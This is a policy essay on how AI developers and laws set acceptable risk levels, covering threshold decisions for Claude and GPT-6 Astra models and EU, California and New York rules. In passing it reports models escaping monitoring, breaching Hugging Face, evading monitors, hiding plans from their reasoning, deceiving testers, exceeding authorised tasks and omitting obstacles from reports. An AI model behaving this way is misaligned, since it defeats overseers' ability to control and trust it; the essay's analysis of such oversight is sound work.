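Even a company with a numerical risk estimate has to allow for the chance that its reasoning is wrong, and doing so can change the final figure greatly. Buhl and colleagues ask developers to state how confident they are in each claim and in the conclusion, and Feakins and colleagues list confidence assessments among the established features of safety cases.

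Suppose a company calculates that a model has a 1 in a million chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, provided its argument is sound. The company is 95% sure that it is. If the argument is wrong, perhaps because the model hid its abilities or a filter wasn't running, the chance is 1 in 1,000. The overall chance is

0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00005

or about 1 in 20,000. That is 50 times the company's calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Further work on the 1 in a million estimate would make almost no difference. This company could not meet the limit of 1 in 10 million in the sample case by Buhl and colleagues, because its calculated figure is already ten times higher. Even a company that calculated no risk at all would have to be more than 99.99% sure of its argument to meet that limit, if being wrong meant the same 1 in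 1,000 chance. Such confidence seems out of reach when outside reviewers are still finding weak steps in the best published examples.

Anthropic's February rating for novel weapons, "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty", gives the level of risk separately from the uncertainty about it. But if that uncertainty includes a real possibility that the risk is high, the rating should be higher.

A company that can't become more confident in its argument can still limit the damage if the argument is wrong. In the example, suppose that releasing the model only to vetted customers would cut the chance of catastrophe, if the argument is wrong, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000. The overall chance of catastrophe would then fall to about 1 in 700,000.

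## What did companies do when a model reached a threshold?

A company that never states how much risk it accepts still has to act when a model reaches a threshold, and its response is evidence of the criterion it uses. A company with a fixed limit would hold the model back until the risk was low enough, however long that took. One that follows ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable) would keep adding safeguards and could name the ones it had rejected as too expensive. One that weighs benefits against risk would point to the model's benefits, and one that relies on comparison would point to other models.

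Anthropic made three revealing decisions between May 2025 and November 2026, and OpenAI made two.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with ASL-3 protections, which it had never used before. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a biological or chemical weapon, though it had not established that it could. It had ruled this out for every earlier model. In one of its trials, people who wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon with Opus 4's help scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet.

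Under the policy then in force, version 2.2, Anthropic had to treat a model as over a threshold unless it could show otherwise, and it added the required safeguards. Such a rule matters when the evidence is mixed. For example, if staff see a 30% chance that a model has crossed the threshold, the company must add safeguards even though it has no proof of danger.

Anthropic had already published its plans for the ASL-3 filters in October 2024, which included checking requests and answers in real time, reviewing conversations afterwards and quickly fixing any weaknesses found. The company announced no delay to Opus 4.

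Anthropic's handling of the security requirements is harder to defend. On 14 May, eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the part of ASL-3 that covers theft of the model's weights. Of the insiders the company had to protect against, the standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who sets out to steal the model. Anthropic called the revision minor, and perhaps it was, but outsiders can't tell whether the company could have met the old requirement on release day.

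The decision is closer to applying a fixed set of required safeguards than to weighing benefits, because Anthropic didn't use the model's benefits to excuse a missing safeguard. But a requirement does little to limit a company that can relax it a week before it applies.

### OpenAI's Astra

OpenAI strengthened its safeguards in June 2025 as its models approached the High level in biology. In February 2026, it released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. Astra later became the first of its models to reach Critical, the top level.

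On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its model Astra was Critical in cybersecurity, a conclusion it had reached the night before. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter controls, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access, and began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent. *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) suggested that this might be the first time a leading laboratory had slowed down because of what its own AI could do.

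By 1 September OpenAI had much stronger evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In trials led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer running it. It also found a way to give an ordinary user account full control of the operating system.

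OpenAI released the model on 3 September as GPT-6 Astra, four weeks after the first warning. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work, and OpenAI planned to give more defenders access later. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI uses separate filters to catch some of the requests that Astra doesn't refuse. OpenAI accepted that these restrictions would also block some legitimate work on fixing security flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

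### Did OpenAI follow its own framework?

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the Preparedness Framework. But the framework requires a halt to development at the Critical threshold, and OpenAI paused only the Astra work that didn't meet the new controls.

OpenAI could defend this on a literal reading, because the halt lasts only until the company has *specified* safeguards that meet a Critical standard, even if it has not yet built or tested them. On that reading, a company can avoid halting by listing its new controls on the day it discovers the danger. But on 7 August OpenAI didn't call its list a Critical standard or explain why the controls on it were enough. It did not say what the safeguards had to achieve until 1 September, when it also announced that they were good enough for release. They had to stop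 malicious users from developing new attacks and quickly contain any harmful action by the model.

OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model became Critical, but it announced the revision on 18 August, eleven days after the warning about Astra, and released Astra under the old version. It did follow the precautionary part of the framework, which applies to models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical as well as those that already have.

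OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, the same test its framework sets for High models. It gave no figure for the remaining risk, and most of the evidence it published compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. For example, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, its systems flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as they flagged Sol.

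That comparison would be enough if the two models could do equal damage. But if Astra misbehaved half as often as Sol and did ten times as much harm each time, the expected harm would be five times greater. The French rule for trams would require OpenAI to account for such differences. The company admits one difference that makes Astra harder to control. The model is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating plans in its written reasoning, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to.

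The release therefore fits a limit chosen by OpenAI's leaders, who judged the risk largely by comparison with an older model. The work before the release looks more like ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable), because OpenAI spent a lot to reduce the risk.

### What OpenAI paid to reduce the risk

OpenAI stopped work several times in the summer and autumn of 2026, and Astra's threshold was only one of the reasons.

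| Reason | What OpenAI stopped | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| A model's breach of Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | After two weeks |
| The breach and the early evidence about Astra | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | 28 August |
| Possible Critical cyber abilities | Astra work that did not meet the new controls | As each piece of work met them |
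| A research model gaining limited internet access | Training and evaluation of its most capable models, from 20 September | 1 October |

The broadest stoppages followed incidents. Reaching the threshold alone led to a narrower pause, limited to Astra and to work without the new controls. The breach also showed that a capability threshold gives no protection from a model that its developer has underestimated. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because the company had underestimated what it could do.

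After the September incident, OpenAI removed live internet access from its frontier training and built a system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

Monitoring is the only one of these measures with a published figure for the resources it requires. OpenAI put it at about 20% of the computing power used by the monitored models. The share of the company's total computing is smaller. If the monitored models used 30% of the total, monitoring would add about 6%. OpenAI later extended the monitoring to customers' use of Astra with tools, at what it called a "significant compute cost".

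Whether that is a good price depends on how much risk the monitoring removes. Suppose that running a model during training costs $100 million, so that monitoring it costs $20 million, and that a disaster would do $200 billion of damage. The monitoring breaks even if it lowers the chance of disaster by 1 in 10,000, because

$200 billion × 1/10,000 = $20 million

Under ALARP with a disproportion factor of 10, OpenAI would have to pay for the monitoring even if it lowered the chance by only 1 in 100,000. The actual reduction is unknown, so the spending is consistent with either rule.

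OpenAI expects to loosen some of the restrictions. It said Astra's safeguards would at first cause "more friction than we ultimately intend", and that it would adjust them to interrupt legitimate work less often. An operator following ALARP could do the same if experience showed that the burden of a safeguard far outweighed the risk it removed. A company weighing benefits against risk could loosen the restrictions sooner, once the benefit to defenders exceeded the added danger.

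### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance that ability against unauthorised behaviour. The Wall Street Journal reported that alignment tests had found more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

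The framework does not specify such a bar. Under the framework, OpenAI may argue that a model with dangerous abilities has shown "sufficiently minimal indications" of behaviour such as deception, but the company has not published how much deception is too much. It is therefore unclear whether the framework required the delay or OpenAI's leaders applied a stricter standard of their own.

Jain's words suggest that OpenAI applied a fixed minimum standard for behaviour. A rule that a new model must be at least as good as the existing one would explain the decision equally well, since GPT-6 Astra was already on sale and a successor that deceived people more would break that rule. The word "balance" could also mean that OpenAI weighed usefulness against misbehaviour. All three criteria lead to the same result here, so the case doesn't show which one OpenAI used.

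The announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, while the industry was under pressure over misuse of its models, so OpenAI may have welcomed the chance to look careful. But it also gave up a planned release, which is better evidence of caution than a promise.

OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Its scores on most alignment tests were about the same as GPT-6 Astra's. It took fewer improper actions in simulated office work, but in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked the work, such as a missing file. The new model presumably passed if the bar was a set of minimum scores, but it would have failed a rule requiring it to do at least as well as the previous model on every test.

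### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold is met if AI has doubled the pace of progress or if Anthropic expects it to. The company said it was relying on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from its current models.

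METR had published its own assessment five days earlier. Using Anthropic's internal data, it estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research, and concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

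The two findings are similar, but METR's is about well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and answers that someone can check. Models may improve faster on those than on messier work, so METR's estimate doesn't prove that progress as a whole had doubled. Still, it makes Anthropic's reliance on future models look like a narrow concession, since METR had found that progress had already doubled on at least one measure.

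Anthropic's policy required very little in response to its declaration. The duty to delay and the mandatory outside review each depend on further conditions, and both apply to models Anthropic already has. Because the declaration is based on models Anthropic expects to have, the company could argue that neither rule applies yet.

The policy Anthropic replaced in February was stricter. Since March 2025, it had required safeguards stronger than ASL-3 for a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. If those safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would have had to pause unless the escape clause applied. The older threshold was worded differently, so the same evidence might not have crossed it. Still, the change removed a possible duty to pause, nine months before Anthropic made its declaration.

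Anthropic's conduct fits benefit-risk weighing, under which a company can acknowledge a danger and proceed. Later that month, Anthropic paused general releases, which was more cautious than the policy required. Benefit-risk weighing leaves so much to a company's leaders that they can choose whether to be this careful.

### Claude Mythos 5.2

In November, Anthropic also judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher threshold for biology, which covers novel chemical and biological weapons. The company had already treated an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, as having reached the lower threshold, which covers known weapons. Mythos 5.2 therefore needed at least ASL-3 protections regardless of the November judgement.

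Crossing the higher threshold would not have blocked the release, so Anthropic would have had little reason to deny that the model had crossed it. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in ability beforehand.

A sudden jump in risk from one model to the next is plausible because an attacker has to complete every stage of making a weapon. Suppose a model's users can reliably complete every stage except one, where they succeed once in 1,000 attempts. If the next model raises that to one in two, their chance of completing the weapon rises 500-fold. A company that finds today's model below the threshold will have little warning of this unless its tests also measure how close the model is to each missing skill.

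Anthropic's decision about Mythos 5.2 is the clearest example of a company using a capability threshold to decide whether a risk is acceptable. Anthropic accepted whatever the model added to the risk of novel weapons because the model was below the threshold.

### Who had to prove what?

| Decision | Effect on release | Criterion that fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | No delay announced | Required safeguards, one of them narrowed shortly before |
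| Astra | Weeks of delay, then restricted cyber functions | A limit chosen by OpenAI's leaders, judged largely by comparison |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved, with a successor released in November | An unpublished standard, or comparison |
| AI research threshold | No general duty to pause | Benefit-risk weighing |
| Mythos 5.2 | Not blocked | Capability threshold |

With both Opus 4 and Astra, the company acted before it had proof that the model was dangerous. In February 2026, Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4.6 to be below the threshold for automating research but still published a sabotage report, which is roughly what crossing the threshold would have required. OpenAI's September proposal for safety documentation during training would also put the burden of proof on the developer.

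The companies assumed the worst when doing so was manageable. For Opus 4, that meant using filters Anthropic had already planned; for Opus 4.6, writing a report; and for GPT-6.1 Astra, a few weeks of delay and more computing. Assuming the worst has not yet required any company to keep a finished model off the market indefinitely. Astra came closest, but OpenAI had a replacement ready within two months.

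### Did the companies move the thresholds?

Anthropic's change to the ASL-3 security standard came closest to the time when the standard mattered. The company also revised its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026, six months before judging Mythos 5.2, and its threshold for AI research in April and July, a few months before declaring that it had crossed that threshold. The July change made the AI research threshold harder to cross, but Anthropic still crossed it, so the change didn't let the company avoid it. The May change made the novel weapons threshold easier to cross in some ways and harder in others, so outsiders can't tell whether Mythos 5.2 would have crossed the old version.

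Companies can have honest reasons to revise a threshold as models approach it. Staff learn which tests are informative and notice ambiguities that didn't matter when the danger was distant. In 2025, Anthropic committed to reevaluating its thresholds whenever it moved to a new set of safeguards. A company could remove much of the suspicion that it changed a threshold for convenience by publishing the results under both the old and new wording, at least for the first model it judges after a change.

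### What could outsiders check?

Outsiders could check more about Astra than about any of the other models, although they couldn't confirm that it was safe. OpenAI is reporting the two new flaws to the people who maintain the software, who can confirm that the flaws are real. That is good evidence of the model's ability, but its good behaviour is harder to establish. In one set of tests, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks along with a tempting opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack those systems in 56% of the tests, and Astra did in none.

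GPT-6 Astra often recognises when someone is testing it. Apollo Research, which had early access to the model, concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests "do not provide substantial evidence" about the model's alignment, according to Transformer, a publication about AI. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the release, objects more generally to drawing conclusions about a model's alignment from counts of flags in everyday tasks. Six days after the release, OpenAI partly conceded the point in a correction to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), adding that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

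For GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI published neither the bar nor the scores that fell short of it, so outsiders can't check the company's most cautious release decision. METR saw far more at Anthropic, but Anthropic's redactions prevent readers from judging whether METR's conclusion or the company's is better supported.

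## What do laws require, and who should set the acceptable level?

A company that breaks its own voluntary safety framework usually risks only embarrassment. Laws in the European Union and California now require the largest developers to manage severe risks and allow penalties for those that don't. New York has passed a similar law. None of the three laws sets a maximum acceptable probability of disaster.

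### The European rule

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning those large enough to harm society as a whole. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice from July 2025, describes one way to comply. Companies can decline to sign the code, but they must then meet the Act's requirements some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

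Under Commitment 4, a company must write down its risk acceptance criteria and follow them. It must divide the risks from weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation of people into tiers. For other systemic risks, it may use different criteria if tiers don't suit them. Each tier must be a measurable threshold for what a model can do, though the company may add estimates of risk or of how the model tends to behave. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached, so the company has to plan for more dangerous capabilities before the model has them.

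The company then explains and justifies how it uses the tiers to decide whether each risk is acceptable, and whether all the risks together are. It must also estimate the probability and severity of each harm, but the estimate can be a word such as "moderate".

The decision has to include a safety margin in case the model becomes more capable after the tests, the tests missed something, or attackers get around the safeguards. Suppose that a company accepts up to 0.01 added successful attacks a year and estimates that its model will add 0.004. If its past estimates were too low by up to a factor of three, it could multiply this one by three, to 0.012, and hold the model back. If it multiplied by two instead, the figure would be 0.008 and it could release the model. The margin only has to be "appropriate", so the choice is largely the company's.

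Finally, the company may develop, sell or use the model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, or soon won't be, it must restrict the model, withdraw it or keep it off the market, as necessary. It must also add safeguards and assess the risks again.

In effect, this requires a fixed risk limit without specifying the number. The rule on going ahead makes no exception when a model is very useful, a safeguard is expensive or a rival is reckless. But a company that accepts 0.05 successful attacks a year could comply as fully as one that accepts 0.01. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that companies choose the level themselves but argues that setting it in advance stops them from adjusting it when a release is near. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* makes much the same argument.

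That protection may be weaker than it sounds, because a company only has to confirm its framework two weeks before it puts a model on the market. It can also revise the framework later, as long as it explains the change in a changelog. A tier written before training would restrain a company much more than one written after staff had seen the test results.

The code also requires less than ALARP. Signatories often have to use state-of-the-art methods, but once a risk is acceptable they don't have to reduce it further, even if they could do so easily. *Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, a legal article, proposes linking the Act's notion of "acceptable residual risk" to ALARP. This would help less with frontier models, because the phrase comes from the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses, such as software for hiring.

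Comparison with other models matters mainly in the rules on protecting a model's weights from theft. A company doesn't have to protect the weights if anyone can already download a more capable model. This is reasonable, because a thief would be better off downloading that model.

### Can Europe enforce it?

The code is voluntary, but the Act behind it is binding. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and older models have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can demand information, test a model and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

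The Commission could therefore reject the level of risk that a company considers acceptable. A few such decisions would start to create the public limit that the code lacks, because other companies would learn which levels the Commission had rejected.

The Commission would need enough staff to do this. The independent experts who led the drafting of the chapter asked it to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people and complained that nobody there was assigned to follow frontier developments. They had written the rules for about 5 to 15 companies, but the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass that mark within a few years.

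### What counts as a catastrophe in California?

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

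This definition sets a minimum severity for the harm but no maximum probability. Suppose one model has a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing an incident that kills 60 people, and another has a 1 in 100,000 chance. If both risks are foreseeable and material, both are catastrophic risks under the law, and the law doesn't forbid releasing either model. The British workplace regulator's limit for industrial sites covers accidents of about the same size, those that kill 50 or more people, but it also sets a maximum frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year.

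SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing the thresholds they use, the safeguards they apply and how they review both before a release. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, including for failing to follow its own framework. Companies are therefore legally bound by the commitments in their frameworks, but they still decide what those commitments are.

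The law also makes specific promises riskier for companies. A model that answered 1 in 10 restricted questions would clearly have violated xAI's old limit. The current wording requires risks to be "determined to be acceptable", so the state would have to show that the company never made that determination or made it improperly. This may or may not have influenced xAI, but other companies have the same reason to avoid numerical limits.

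*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, presents SB 53 chiefly as a way to generate evidence for later policies. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and public bodies check their claims. The law sets no limit on risk, but this is not a defect if its aim is to generate evidence. But the report also says that California will need better ways to assess models and enough information about serious incidents, and that more policies should follow SB 53.

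### The ban that New York dropped

New York's legislature originally went further. In June 2025 it passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which banned releasing a model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after she and the legislature agreed on amendments that removed the ban and brought the act close to California's law. The amended act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it relies on published frameworks and incident reports.

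The ban would have been an acceptance criterion, even without a number. American courts often decide whether a risk is unreasonable by comparing the burden of a precaution with the probability and size of the harm it would prevent. That test would allow the chemical plant in the earlier example to leave out a shut-off system that cost five times its benefit, whereas ALARP might require it, so the ban's standard was probably weaker than the British one. But the state could have argued that a company had accepted too much risk, even if the company's own framework allowed it.

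### OpenAI's legal framework

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, in response to both the European and the Californian rules. Under it, OpenAI will not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels" unless further measures "sufficiently minimize risk". OpenAI defines neither phrase, so the legal document has the same gap as the voluntary one.

| | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (legal) |
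|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| Main thresholds for biological weapons and cyberattacks | High and Critical | Tiers 2 and 3, in very similar words |
| Manipulation | Outside the framework | Included, but without published tiers |
| Safety margin | No general requirement | "Appropriate" |
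| If a rival releases a dangerous model | OpenAI may reduce its safeguards, on conditions | No such clause |
| Most dangerous models | Halt development until safeguards are specified | No explicit halt |

The lower figure for severe harm may achieve little in practice, even though it makes the legal framework look far stricter, because the tiers describe almost the same abilities as before. A model in the lowest cyber tier may still give "material technical assistance" to attackers who use known methods. The NotPetya worm of 2017 relied largely on known methods and did damage estimated at $10 billion. A model could therefore stay in the lowest tier and still contribute to a catastrophe as California defines it.

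A more useful difference is that the other document has no competitor clause. If a rival released a model without safeguards, the Preparedness Framework might let OpenAI loosen its own, but the law would still require OpenAI to follow the other document. OpenAI would have to amend that document or argue that the risk remained acceptable with weaker safeguards.

OpenAI also says that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Its framework includes none of these estimates, which anyone would need to compare a model with a fixed limit. OpenAI does take some precautions, such as treating a single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, since better tools may bring out more. It has also treated models as over a threshold when it couldn't rule that out.

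The legal framework is looser on development than the voluntary one, and perhaps looser than the European code. The code forbids a company to continue developing a model whose risks are unacceptable. OpenAI says it may approve further development when the risk is acceptable, but when the risk is too high, it expressly rules out only deployment.

The code also requires tiers for manipulation, but OpenAI calls its approach to this risk "exploratory" and expects to rely more on monitoring after release. OpenAI publishes a summary of its European framework, so the full version may say more.

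### Anthropic's legal framework

Anthropic also keeps two documents. Its Frontier Compliance Framework is for SB 53 and other legal requirements, while its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary and, Anthropic says, may go beyond the law or differ from it. The compliance framework covers some dangers that Anthropic's February risk report did not rate, including cyberattacks and nuclear weapons. But where the voluntary policy is more demanding, a company that separates the two leaves its stricter commitments outside the document that California can enforce.

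Anthropic's voluntary policy could also conflict with the European code. The policy no longer commits Anthropic to keeping risk at acceptable levels, but Anthropic has signed the code, which requires it to find its models' risks acceptable before going ahead. A risk report that found a model's risk unacceptable but justified by the benefits could satisfy the policy but would break the code. Anthropic can avoid the conflict by setting a high limit for acceptable risk, which the code leaves it fairly free to do.

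Anthropic has changed its compliance framework along with its voluntary policy. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of how companies alter their safety frameworks, reproduces the compliance framework's changelog. Anthropic revised the tiers for all four risk categories on 2 March, shortly after it rewrote the voluntary policy. On 8 June it changed the thresholds for automated research and novel weapons, and on 24 July it changed the automated research threshold again to match version 3.4. A legal duty to follow a framework doesn't hold a company to a level of risk if the company can revise the framework three times in five months.

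Anthropic published the compliance framework shortly before SB 53 took effect, and argued at the time that the law would stop companies from "quietly" abandoning such commitments. The changelog partly supports this, since it publicly shows that the tiers changed and when. But the three earlier versions were missing from Anthropic's portal when the study collected its documents, which made it hard to compare the old wording with the new.

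### A power to block releases

In June 2026, Anthropic called for governments to have the power to stop a model's release, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. In October the press obtained a draft federal bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage.

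The bill's harm threshold is similar to California's, but the word "imminent" makes the test harder to meet. If a model creates a 1% chance each year of an epidemic that kills a million people, the expected toll is 10,000 deaths a year. That danger is foreseeable, but few people would call the epidemic imminent. The bill might therefore allow the government to stop a smaller disaster that was about to happen, but not a larger one that was quite likely over a decade.

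Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. He argues that the draft might make it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release than it is now, and that passing it could forestall stronger laws. If he is right, the draft would be hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own published proposal, which says Congress should override state laws only with a federal regime at least as strong as the toughest measures in that proposal.

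Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft put existing proposals into legislative language for a few congressional offices and left out some things the company would like to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and objects that a draft bill shows lawmakers what a company is asking for, so an incomplete one still sets a low starting point. Within days, Anthropic said it would revise the text, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

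### The case for public limits

The company that decides on a release profits from it, while most of the people at risk have no say. Even an honest company has reason to accept more risk than the public would, because it can't lose more than it owns.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a release would earn a company $2 billion and be worth another $3 billion to its customers, but carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that does $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so society expects to lose $5 billion. If the company is worth $1 trillion, its owners can lose at most that much, so their expected loss is only $1 billion. They therefore expect to gain $1 billion by releasing the model. Making the company liable for the damage would not fix this, because it couldn't pay for all of it.

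In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr estimated from accident statistics that people accept risks about 1,000 times greater when they choose them, as skiers do, than when others impose them. Psychologists who later surveyed people found that they also accept less risk from hazards that are dreaded or unfamiliar, and an epidemic designed with AI would be both. In a Gallup survey from 2025, 80% of American adults wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed development. These findings favour caution, but a regulator can't tell from them what probability of an AI disaster people would tolerate.

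The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) argues that the government, accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide which risks society should accept. It identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, the first of which is that nobody has defined acceptable harms or risk thresholds. Others include having no power to halt a deployment and no requirement for evidence of safety before release. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, but it depends on the companies' cooperation and is not a regulator. If it found a model too dangerous and the company disagreed, there would be no guarantee that anyone would act on the finding.

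The government has not committed itself. In September its AI minister, Narayan (2026), told the committee's chair that it was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". A limit set by Britain would also have restricted reach. The committee notes that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models, and it has asked for evidence on how Britain could secure an international convention on AI safety in 2027.

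### The case for leaving it to companies

Defenders of company discretion can point to how poorly the risks are understood. A House of Commons Library briefing, Rough's *AI safety* (2026), records continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. A legislature that chose a number now might choose badly and find it hard to change. Singer and colleagues describe a dilemma between acting early, which may entrench ineffective policies, and waiting, which may leave society exposed. Europe's threshold of 10²⁵ operations is a small example of the problem with acting too early, since the experts who drafted the safety chapter already expected the threshold to cover far too many models.

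Companies also hold much of the technical knowledge, and they can rewrite a test in weeks. Governments have their own reasons to judge badly, such as wanting their national companies to win or wanting to use a veto to extract favours. A public limit that nobody could check might be worse than none if it led to official approval of a dangerous model.

These are good reasons to let companies design the tests and choose the safeguards, but much weaker reasons to let them decide how much danger other people should live with. A biologist at an AI company may be the best person to estimate the chance that a model will help to cause an epidemic, but has no special authority to say whether a 1 in 10,000 chance is worth taking. Uncertainty about the risk isn't a reason to let the company set the limit either, because a company that can't measure the risk well enough to apply a regulator's limit also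 can't know whether it is meeting its own.

British ministers used imperfect estimates to judge the risks at Canvey Island just tolerable, but those estimates were for real installations, and Parliament could debate them. AI companies have published almost nothing comparable.

A government could begin by requiring each company to state the highest probability of catastrophe it would accept from its models. A company can choose this figure without measuring anything, even if it can't yet show that it meets it. If one company chose 1 in 1,000 a year and another 1 in a million, legislators could debate specific figures. The requirement would have to apply to every company, because the first to volunteer a number would attract most of the criticism and, in California, face some legal risk.

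## What would each criterion decide about the same uncertain model?

A company that published the highest probability of catastrophe it would accept would still have to decide how to apply that limit to a risk it can't measure well. A hypothetical case shows how much this choice matters.

Suppose that a finished model might cause a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, with deaths converted into money. Staff find three yearly probabilities equally plausible: 1 in a million, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. They give the middle one as their best estimate. The mean of the three is

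(0.000001 + 0.0001 + 0.01) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.0034

or about 1 in 300. Releasing the model would bring society $2 billion a year in benefits. A safeguard would cost $300 million a year and cut the probability by 90%. The fixed risk limit is 1 in 100,000 a year. ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable) has an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 a year and a disproportion factor of 10.

### From the best estimate to the mean

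On the best estimate, the expected harm without the safeguard is $100 million a year ($1 trillion × 1/10,000). The safeguard lowers the probability to 1 in 100,000, which cuts the expected harm to $10 million a year.

The safeguard reduces the risk from ten times the fixed limit to exactly the limit, so the company may release the model only with the safeguard.

ALARP leads to the same decision by another route. The risk is already below the upper limit of 1 in 1,000, so the company has to compare the safeguard's cost with the $90 million of expected harm it prevents:

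$300 million ÷ $90 million ≈ 3.3

This is below 10, so the cost isn't grossly disproportionate and the company must install the safeguard.

Benefit-risk weighing compares the net benefit of each option:

- without the safeguard: $2 billion − $0.10 billion = $1.90 billion
- with the safeguard: $2 billion − $0.30 billion − $0.01 billion = $1.69 billion

The company releases the model without the safeguard.

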